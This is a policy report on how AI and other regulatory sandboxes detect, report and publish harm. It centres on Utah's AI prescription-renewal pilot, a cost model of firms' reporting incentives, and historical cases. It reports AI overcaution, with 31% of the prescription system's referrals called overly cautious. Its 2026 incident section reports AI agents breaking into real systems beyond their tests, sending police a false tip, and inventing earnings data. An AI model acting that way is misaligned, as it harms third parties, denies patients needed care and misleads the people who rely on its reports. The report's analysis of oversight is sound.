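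Doctronic also promised to have a language model check every patient interaction and to send urgent warnings to physicians. The model can read all 20,000 conversations, which physicians will not do in phase three. It could flag a case where a patient mentions black stools and still gets a blood thinner. But it reads the same conversation as the system that made the decision, so it cannot detect a kidney problem that never came up.

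### What patients and pharmacists can see

Before the system handles a request, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI and how to complain to the state, so a patient who develops a rash, for example, knows whom to contact. Pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI, which may lead them to check an unusual dose more carefully, and they can refer the renewal to one of the firm's physicians.

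The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that first-hand reports from patients inform its audits. It asks people to send general concerns to its own address, complaints about a clinician to the licensing division, and complaints about deceptive practices to the consumer protection division. An injured patient may not know where to send a complaint. If a prescription renewed by an AI carries a physician's name, the patient could reasonably complain to the licensing division about the physician, and the AI office would then depend on that division to pass the complaint on.

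After three months, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office had received only customer support questions unrelated to safety, which it referred to the firm. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring about sudden, obvious harms, but much less so about the harm that worried Utah's doctors, who wrote that patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Someone whose blood pressure tablet no longer works well enough may feel fine and so have no reason to report a problem.

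Refusals can cause harm too. Physicians called 31% of the system's referrals overly cautious, and some of those referrals may have delayed a drug the patient needed. The office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, so unnecessary delays matter. Yet the agreement's clause on adverse outcomes covers only those that result "from a renewal". If a patient had a stroke after the system failed to renew a blood thinner, Doctronic would have to report the stroke under that clause only if the clause were read broadly, although it would have to pass on a complaint.

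Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. TechTarget quoted the office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and saying it was not rushing to reduce it. To know when the system should approve more requests, the state would need to count harm from refusals as well as from renewals.

An older Utah pilot took a different approach to patients who may not speak up. In December 2024 the state signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which develops a mental wellness app for teenage students. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the firm had to set up a procedure for passing severe cases to trusted adults. An adult who knows the student can notice a decline that continues after the student closes the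 app. But the procedure starts with the app, so it could miss a student who hides how bad things are.

### Follow-up visits and records

The state's May memorandum came closest to providing the missing investigation of harm. After members of the pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed new conditions for those drugs. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.

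Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. Those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit after 90 days. These intervals fit how the drugs cause harm. A bleed can happen at any time, so the questions come with every refill, while bone damage from steroids builds up slowly and needs an examination.

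The proposals did not single out ticagrelor for screening, although the agreement lists it in the same class as the three blood thinners. The office's list of contract changes includes the new phase-two threshold and the removal of two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, but not the screening questions or the visits. The original agreement limits how many refills a patient can get before they must see a clinician. That clinician may have no connection with Doctronic, and the agreement does not require them to report side effects to the company or the state.

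Checking records could identify some of the patients who miss a visit. The reporting clauses do not require anyone to check whether Doctronic's patients later went to hospital, but the system already searches dispensing records before it renews a drug. A second search three months later could show that the patient had stopped collecting the drug, or that another doctor had halved the dose. Either result might have an innocent explanation, such as a move to another state, but it would still give a physician a reason to call the patient.

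Hospital records would add the serious cases. A search of them could find the internal bleed from the invented blood-thinner case even if neither the patient nor the emergency doctor had heard of the AI. It would also find many unrelated illnesses, so it would need a comparison group, as a trial does. The search would still miss a cyclist hit by a patient on the wrong sedative, because the cyclist was never Doctronic's patient.

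The patients who could benefit most from the pilot may be the hardest to monitor for harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. An AI that renews prescriptions at any hour could help them a great deal, but they are also less likely to have a doctor who would notice harm, or a complete health record in which a supervisor could find it.

### The call to suspend the pilot

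The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. The signatories said the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that refills are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works.

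The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They pointed to the monthly reports and their power to change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the agreement and referral rates. The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

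The state's reply was strong for the first phase, because when a physician approves every prescription, suspending the system would prevent few errors. It is weaker for later phases. Agreement and referral rates measure how the AI compares with physicians who see the same file, but they don't measure what happens to patients afterwards, which also worried the board.

Critics outside Utah questioned who was checking the firm. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded refill data before launch. He said officials were mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith". Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, argued that the contract was unclear about the firm's accountability when an error injures a patient. TechTarget also reports her warning that vendors may change a tool after it is adopted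 without facing the same scrutiny again.

The office has acted on some of these objections. It found that Doctronic's terms of service said the firm "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It now says that participating firms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that it verifies key figures. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that an independent evaluation has begun and lists Mello as a member of the state's healthcare advisory group.

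The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than 100% agreement, since two careful doctors can differ over the same patient. However, the agreement rates would still match if the AI and all the physicians lacked the same laboratory result.

### The federal regulator keeps its distance

The FDA could require more, but it has taken a hands-off approach. A spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging medical innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Doctronic's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said in the Tribune Chronicle's *Is AI the right prescription* (2026).

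An analysis from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills, also concludes that it "should probably be considered a device". Utah says its agreements adjust only state law and leave the FDA's powers unchanged. That is correct, but the firm may also have needed federal permission.

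Whether the FDA treats the pilot as a study of an unapproved device affects who looks for harm. If it did, the firm would normally need an investigator and an ethics board, and the reporting deadlines for device trials would apply. As long as the FDA does not intervene, patients have only the safeguards that Utah negotiated.

### Stricter terms for newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah expanded its programme. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), Legion Health and August AI join Doctronic in renewing prescriptions. Nolla Health's system may diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness offers assessments and exercises as physical therapy after childbirth. The state calls the acne and physical therapy projects "care pathway" pilots and supervises them more strictly, because they can begin treatment instead of continuing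 it.

| Term | Doctronic's original agreement | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | One physician | Two independent physicians for prescriptions |
| Condition for lighter review | Benchmarks without a minimum agreement rate | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event |
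| Deadline for severe harm | None | 24 hours |
| Response to severe harm | The office may ask for a plan if the firm breaches its duties | Automatic pause and a return to full physician review |
| Outside audit | None in the agreement; added during the pilot | Technical auditors and academic health organisations |

A "hard stop" is a condition in which the system must not continue, such as pregnancy in the acne pilot. Requiring zero missed stops is useful because a system that agrees with physicians 99% of the time could still prescribe to a patient it should have turned away.

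Whether a system meets the 95% threshold depends heavily on how the state calculates agreement. Doctronic's system would have failed with 91% agreement based on the first physician's judgement alone, but passed with 97% once the second physician's judgement was counted. The new pilots use two independent reviewers from the start, which should make it harder to consult the second only when the first objects. The state would still have to specify whether a split decision counts as agreement.

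The 24-hour rule fills the clearest gap in Doctronic's agreement, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not say in its summary whether the period starts when the event happens or when the firm discovers it. The rule also relies on somebody recognising the event. Harm from acne creams and exercises is sometimes easier to recognise, because a patient will usually notice a burning rash or a sore back within days and may connect it with the treatment. But a patient who becomes pregnant a month after starting a cream would already have passed the first check, and the system would need to ask again to find out.

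Outside auditors can test whether a firm has described its system accurately, which monthly reports alone cannot do. The auditors receive decision logs without patients' identities, which protects privacy but prevents them from matching a renewal with a hospital admission two weeks later. A trusted body could match the records first and then remove the names. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, and they could supply the admissions data. Unless the records are matched, auditors can confirm that the system followed its rules but cannot tell whether patients came to harm.

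## Why firms report harm or keep silent

A firm that knows its test has injured somebody must still decide whether to tell the supervisor. If it reports the harm, it may be sued and may lose the exemption and some customers, risks it avoids by staying silent unless the harm comes to light in another way. A simple model of this choice shows which rules make reporting worthwhile for firms, although some have kept silent even when reporting was the better choice under the model.

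### A model of the choice

Suppose a firm cares only about money. If it reports an injury, it bears the costs that follow once the harm is known. If it keeps silent, it bears those costs only if somebody finds out, but then it also pays an added penalty for concealment. The firm does better by reporting when:

*cost of reporting < chance of being found out × (cost of the harm becoming known + added penalty for concealment)*

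In the invented example of the prescription chatbot, a patient bled internally after a doubled dose. Reporting the bleed costs the firm $2 million: $1.2 million in damages, $500,000 in lost income because the state ends the waiver, and $300,000 from customers who leave. If the firm hides the bleed and is found out, it pays the same $2 million plus a $1 million penalty. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs $600,000 on average, so the firm says nothing. It would report only if the chance of discovery were above two in three.

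Changes to the rules can lower that threshold. Each row below keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of being found out | Firm reports if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report ends the exemption | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | 67% |
| The exemption survives a prompt report | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | 50% |
| Concealment forfeits relief from a $2 million fine | $1.5 million | $5.0 million | 30% |
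| An insurer pays the damages, but only after a prompt report | $0.3 million | $5.0 million | 6% |

Utah's earlier law belonged in the first row, because a firm that reported harm could lose its place in the programme. The EU's relief from fines can work like the third row if the sandbox plan requires reporting. Civil liability is the largest cost in this example, and insurance reduces it for the firm without taking compensation away from the patient. Publicity matters most when the other costs are low. If twice as many customers left, the threshold would rise only from 67% to 70% in the first row but would almost double, to 11%, in the last.

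The model leaves out the option of saving money by not looking for bleeds. A firm can hardly be guilty of hiding a bleed it didn't know about. If firms have no duty to monitor their tests, a harsh penalty for concealment therefore rewards those that know little about them.

### Gene-therapy trials in the 1990s

Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999 at age 18, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified virus into an artery leading to his liver. He had a mild form of a genetic disorder and had joined a safety study that could not be expected to benefit him. In *The Gelsinger Case*, Steinbrook calls his death the first that doctors directly attributed to gene transfer.

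Investigators in such trials had to report serious adverse events immediately to both the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. After Gelsinger's death the NIH pressed them to comply, and they sent in many late reports. These brought the total to 691 serious events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen before, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a digest of a Washington Post story. Investigators had therefore reported only 39 events properly, or fewer than 6%.

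The digest goes too far in describing all 691 events as results of gene therapy. An advisory group pointed out in NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that most trials enrolled a few very ill patients, many of whom would have deteriorated anyway. The figure counts missing reports and is little evidence of how many patients the treatment hurt. But the missing reports kept the NIH from comparing events across trials.

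The researchers' explanations fit the model fairly well. Some admitted that public disclosure could "shake investor confidence in a gene therapy company". The NIH treated the reports it received as public, while the law required the FDA to keep its reports confidential, so only reports to the NIH carried this risk. Other researchers said they thought their duty to report to the NIH had lapsed when the agency lost its power to approve trials. Every approval letter stated the duty plainly, but a researcher might reasonably have expected less trouble from an agency that could no longer stop a trial.

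Large sums depended on the field's reputation. James Wilson, who sponsored the Pennsylvania study, and his family held a 30% stake in Genovo, which gave his institute more than $4 million a year. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million, according to Steinbrook. None of this proves that money caused any particular lapse. The FDA closed the institute's trials in January 2000 and later cited six violations of federal rules. The university and a partner hospital settled with the Justice Department in 2005 for a little over $500,000 each.

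According to NIH, the advisory group recommended that serious adverse events not count as trade secrets, and that officials protect the patient's identity instead. The Texas waiver law takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires the state to keep firms' "other sensitive information" confidential, with no stated exception for injuries.

### Cruise hides what its cameras recorded

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that held state permits. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

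Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. In meetings with officials, staff relied on a video of the crash and did not mention the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department then obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

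Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted filing a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, though it also cited costs and competition. The crash alone might have led to some of this, because the state had also judged the cars unsafe.

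According to the model, Cruise should have reported everything. The injured woman survived, emergency workers had freed her, several agencies were asking questions, and the company's own cameras had recorded the dragging, so the chance of discovery was close to 100%. Quinn Emanuel blamed its failure to do so on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The law firm also found that executives had focused on press reports that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact.

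A larger fine might not have deterred a company that was not weighing the risks. A better form could have helped by requiring the company to state whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact and what happened to the person. An employee would then have had to lie to hide those facts, rather than just leave them out.

### Uber and the state that did not ask

In 2015 Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in the state, which did not require them to report crashes or the moments when a safety driver had to take over. Uber could therefore stay silent about a minor crash without hiding anything it had to report. California required companies to report both crashes and takeovers. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a Californian test permit, California revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona.

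On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Nobody could have hidden her death, but light reporting rules can let firms keep quiet about earlier warnings. Uber had received such a warning five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck unit, emailed executives that the company's test cars were routinely in accidents. The news site The Information later revealed the email.

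In the model's terms, the added penalty for concealment was zero, so a firm that cared only about money would never volunteer such a warning. A regulator probably could not have acted on Miller's email in five days. But if Arizona had required firms to report crashes, it would have had months of reports to act on. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, concluded that a phone had distracted the safety driver, and it listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

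### What AI developers disclosed in autumn 2026

AI developers made a series of disclosures after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. These firms had no exemption to lose and no clear duty to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that no U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will set a shorter main deadline of 72 hours in 2027, but they use essentially the same narrow definition, and no breakout so far has clearly met it.

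| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected body was told | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Google model breaks into three companies' systems | May | Late July, according to the outside tester | Date not public | 18 September |

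The delays in reporting the Medicare breach had different causes. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, in a review of billions of test and training runs, then waited four more weeks before telling the Australian government. It sent the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the company's response. The EU's ordinary 15-day limit for serious incidents would have allowed enough time for a first notice, since OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

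An Anthropic model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a fake tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anybody at the company knew about the tip, so better monitoring could have saved two months. A stricter deadline that ran from discovery would have saved a few days at most.

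Google's case fits the model best. Gemini was supposed to attack a fictional company in an exercise, but the company shared its name with a real one and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The outside tester, Irregular, says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google had contacted the companies concerned, but it confirmed the break-ins publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

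One firm's disclosure also made it more likely that incidents at other firms would be discovered, partly because several labs used the same tester. After OpenAI went public, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic could have run the first search months earlier, but it had less reason to before OpenAI's disclosure.

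A firm may report an incident even when it is unlikely to be found out. The Philadelphia site had marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police found it only after Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. The company could probably have kept quiet about the tip without much risk. Perhaps it valued a reputation for candour, or wanted to influence the coming rules. Nobody was hurt, which made the disclosures easier, so they are weak evidence that a developer would admit to a patient's death.

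OpenAI formalised its practice on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour. In one, a model that could not retrieve some earnings data made it up. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases, which will generally be the ones involving third parties, have no fixed limit, so the public may wait longest to hear about incidents that affected people outside the company.

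Voluntary disclosure also lets the firm choose which questions to answer. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic's response did not address the question, so a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar repeats it. The answer would show whether the firm had missed a warning, which a supervisor would most want to know and a plaintiff's lawyer could best use.

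### Protection for prompt reports

Hoefer points out that a frank report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident, because it explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Any reporting rule has to solve this problem.

American aviation deals with this by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics write to NASA about mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the accounts. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they have had no other violation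 in the past five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

If the scheme applied to the prescription chatbot, it would cover the doubled dose that a pharmacist caught, but not the one that made a patient bleed. That limit seems right, because firms have few other reasons to report near misses and nobody needs compensation for them. The aviation scheme protects individuals rather than airlines, so a sandbox version would need to cover the engineer who noticed the error as well as the firm.

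GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a British and American think tank, recommends pilot schemes that give firms a legal "safe harbor" for candid early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. If such a shield blocked the patient's lawsuit, the patient would lose a chance at compensation so that the firm would report honestly. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but still let the patient obtain the chatbot's logs and sue on the basis of those.

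IAPS also proposes a kind of bond. Developers would pay a sum when they join the scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. If the chatbot firm had $1 million at stake, being found out would cost it $4 million instead of $3 million, and the threshold in the first row of the table would fall from 67% to 50%. A large company would barely notice such a deposit, but a start-up might not be able to raise it.

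### Other people who can speak

A second group of remedies raises the chance of discovery. Suppose 100 employees know about an injury and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance of reporting to 2%, the overall chance rises to 87%. In a start-up where only five people know, the same protection raises the overall chance from 5% to 10%. Whistleblower laws therefore add least to the chance of discovery in the small firms that many sandboxes were set up to attract.

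OpenAI's scheme lets any employee flag a case and appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. Miller's email to Uber's executives shows the limits of an internal route, because the executives he warned were the ones who would have had to stop the tests. Article 87 of the AI Act offers an external route by extending the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. That protection has a gap, because a firm that keeps quiet about a near miss often hasn't infringed the Act.

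Affected people can also report harm themselves, if they know about it. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach five days before OpenAI did, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for almost three months without noticing it. Patients are more often unaware of the harm, as the police were, so a complaints address helps only if the firm also has to tell them that an AI system made the decision.

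Several researchers therefore favour combining channels. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, draw on reporting systems in other sectors to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries and discusses using voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. In a small sandbox, the supervisor can check a firm's mandatory report against complaints or hospital records. If a hospital reports an injury that the firm did not, the supervisor learns that the product may be harmful and that the firm may have missed or withheld the injury.

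### Penalties for leaving things out

Penalties work better when they are lighter for late reports than for hidden injuries. Suppose the chatbot firm discovers in March that a patient bled in January. If the law punishes lateness as severely as concealment, the firm gains nothing by coming forward. The federal SANDBOX Act comes close to this mistake because its 72-hour reporting period starts with the incident. A supervisor could instead impose a small fine or none for a late report that the firm volunteers, and a large fine for an injury that somebody else uncovers.

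The harder a harm is to detect, the larger the penalty for hiding it has to be. In the first row of the table, with a 20% chance of discovery, the added penalty would have to exceed $8 million before the firm reported. Few start-ups could pay that, and the AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small firms. For these firms, lowering the cost of reporting and raising the chance of discovery is more realistic than threatening a fine that would bankrupt them.

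Firms that avoid looking for harm need a separate rule. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, so that investigators could reconstruct incidents the firm never looked for. In October, U.S. security and standards agencies published voluntary practices that also call for tamper-resistant logs. A waiver agreement could require such logs and treat missing ones as a breach, even if nobody was hurt.

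### Whether reporting duties drive firms away

Firms can often choose where to test, and critics of strict rules worry that firms will avoid supervisors who demand too much. The public might then lose even the limited information that a sandbox provides. Uber's move to Arizona is evidence that firms will avoid strict supervisors, although the dispute was over the whole permit and not only reporting.

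Later events in California suggest the opposite. Uber obtained a Californian permit within about three months, and by early 2018 about fifty companies held one, despite the duty to report crashes. In Utah, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness joined the programme in October 2026 despite the stricter reporting terms for their pilots. Neither case is conclusive. Firms may have accepted the terms because California had the engineers and Utah offered relief that was hard to get elsewhere, and nobody can count the firms that read the terms and never applied.

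Under the model, a duty to report would most deter firms that expect to hurt people, and a supervisor should not mind losing those firms. If a test has a 5% chance of seriously injuring one person, and reporting the injury would cost $2 million, the duty costs the firm $100,000 on average. If the chance is 50%, it costs $1 million. Fixed costs are a better reason for concern, because a careful start-up needs the same logs, forms and follow-up calls as a careless one, and may have three employees to do the work. A supervisor could supply the forms and pay for some of the follow-up without relaxing the duty.

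Whether a firm reports harm depends heavily on where else it could test. In the EU, a firm that leaves a sandbox to test a high-risk system on the public must still report serious incidents. An American firm can look for a more lenient state, and a firm in either place can test internally, where the incidents of 2026 happened and few reporting duties apply. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. For developers of the most advanced models, that would remove much of the advantage of unsupervised testing.

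## What financial and legal services sandboxes have published about harm

When a firm reports harm, the supervisor still has to decide what to tell the public. Financial regulators have run sandboxes since 2016, long enough to build up a public record, and Utah opened one for legal services in 2020. How much a reader can learn about safety from such a record depends on whether anyone counted harm to consumers, whether anyone recorded exposure (the number of people who could have been harmed or transactions that could have gone wrong), whether the programme published either figure, and whether an outsider could check it.

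The table gives short answers for four programmes: the FCA's original sandbox, its newer AI Live Testing scheme, a U.S. regulator's promise not to act against the AI lender Upstart, and Utah's legal services sandbox.

| Programme | Harm counted | Exposure recorded | Published | Open to outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox, first year | No count in the FCA's review | Volume limits for many tests | Completed tests, launches and funding | No |
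| AI Live Testing | Depends on each firm's test plan | Depends on each firm's test plan | Good and poor practice; evaluation due in early 2027 | Not so far |
| Upstart's no-action letter | Tests for discrimination | Applications and loans | Selected results | Partly, through a private agreement |
| Utah legal services sandbox | Complaints classed as harm-related | Services delivered | Both, regularly | The totals, but not the complaints behind them |

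### What the FCA counted

The FCA took precautions against harm in its first sandbox tests. Every firm needed a plan to close its test at any point with as little damage to customers as possible. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. A firm that promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days, or lend them most of the home's value, had to hold extra capital in case it could not sell the homes.

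Some of these precautions could also have produced data on near misses. One firm's software automatically sent customers financial advice but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. A qualified adviser checked the advice before the second message went out. The firm could have measured the software's error rate, at almost no extra cost, by recording how often the adviser found a mistake.

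The FCA published no figure for harm in its 2017 review of the sandbox's first year. It reported that 146 firms had applied, it had accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were still testing. Three-quarters of the first group had completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed testing had attracted investment during or after the test.

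The review lists three signs of success in protecting consumers: all tests followed the standard safeguards, the FCA and the firms designed extra safeguards for particular tests, and one firm successfully used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. The first two are precautions, and the third is a commercial failure. The review gives no figures for complaints, refunds, financial losses or customers. Firms had to submit final reports on their tests, but the review only summarises these reports and doesn't reproduce them.

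The FCA set up the sandbox mainly to promote competition in consumers' interests, so it had reason to count launches. The review also describes some risks that the tests revealed, such as swings in the value of digital currencies during a transfer. But the FCA could have learned more about harm from one test, in which a large firm and a technology company tried a tool that found money customers could afford to move into savings. The tool's users saved significantly more than a comparison group. The companies could also have compared the two groups' overdraft charges to find out whether the tool sometimes moved money that customers needed for bills.

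Later evaluations also concentrated on firms. Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) describes a survey of companies that had used the sandbox. The companies broadly supported it but had trouble finding customers to test on and wanted more clarity about how a test should end. The survey did not include customers who had received bad advice. In April 2026 the FCA reported a 49% rise in applications to its sandbox and a related service, a figure that measures demand from firms.

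### Investment, competition and a state cap

The best-known outside study of the FCA sandbox, by Cornelli and colleagues, compared firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not, and found that entry increased the capital firms raised by about 15%. Ahern reads this and related research as a sign that investors welcome lower regulatory risk.

The study provides no evidence of whether customers were harmed, because investors and customers can fare differently. Suppose a firm's budgeting app causes a few hundred people to miss a bill, and each pays a £12 late fee. Few of them would complain over £12, so the firm's income and its appeal to investors would hardly change. Investors might react to a scandal, but only after somebody had discovered the harm.

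Cross-country surveys have also mostly covered markets. The World Bank counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions in 2020. According to Ahern, policymakers gave the bank mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition, and the bank noted that sandboxes use a lot of staff time to help few firms. More competition may lower prices for consumers, but measuring it does not show whether a particular test harmed them.

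Arizona opened the first state financial sandbox in the United States in 2018. Its law generally limited a test to 10,000 consumers, so outsiders know the most people a test could reach, but a firm allowed to serve 10,000 might have served only 40. The law also required a firm whose product failed during the test to notify the state's attorney general and explain how it had protected consumers. This requirement might never have applied to a loan app that made money by overcharging some of its users, because the app would not have failed in this sense.

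### AI Live Testing

The FCA could also collect evidence about harm through its newer scheme, AI Live Testing. Firms in the scheme use AI systems on real customers with help from the FCA and Advai, an AI testing company. In April, the FCA (2026) named seven firms in the first group, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander, and eight in the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. The second group's projects include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, and payments by AI agents.

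Most firms in the scheme probably need no exemption, because the FCA expects them to hold the ordinary licences already. However, its *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* allow it to consider waiving or modifying rules where appropriate. Before the live test, the firm, the FCA and Advai discuss the main risks, the safeguards, and how the firm would deal with any harm. The firm then monitors the system for those risks, and the FCA "may ask" for the monitoring information.

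The terms do not require firms to report incidents or set a deadline for doing so. The FCA's general rules require a licensed firm to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which would cover a serious failure. But if an AI agent paid a customer's rent twice, leaving the account overdrawn until the bank reversed the payment the next day, the bank could reasonably decide that it did not have to disclose the error. If three banks in the scheme each made that decision, the FCA could miss a weakness that their agents had in common.

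The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Some respondents proposed an incident repository, monitored by the FCA, to which firms would submit anonymised data on how their systems performed. A few firms wanted a safe harbour that would give "proportionate regulatory comfort" to firms that shared their findings, including failures. The FCA replied that it would consider the suggestions.

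Respondents also wanted the scheme kept separate from the FCA's ordinary supervision of firms. Separation might encourage firms to be frank, as it does in NASA's aviation reporting scheme. But if the testing team could not tell supervisors what it learned, they might let the bank extend a faulty payment agent to all its customers. The FCA could protect minor admissions while requiring the testing team to pass on anything that put customers at serious risk.

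Respondents repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories, partly because firms trust examples from their peers more than theoretical advice. Under the terms, the FCA will seek approval before sharing confidential information, so its published examples could favour tests that went well. The EU's exit reports could have the same bias.

So far, the FCA has published practical lessons. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from live testing. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance concentrates on consumer protection and vulnerable customers, governance, and keeping services running. In November the FCA (2026) launched a platform with real-world examples of AI use to help firms spot trends and opportunities. An example of poor practice can warn other firms about a mistake, but it does not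 show what proportion of customers the mistake affected.

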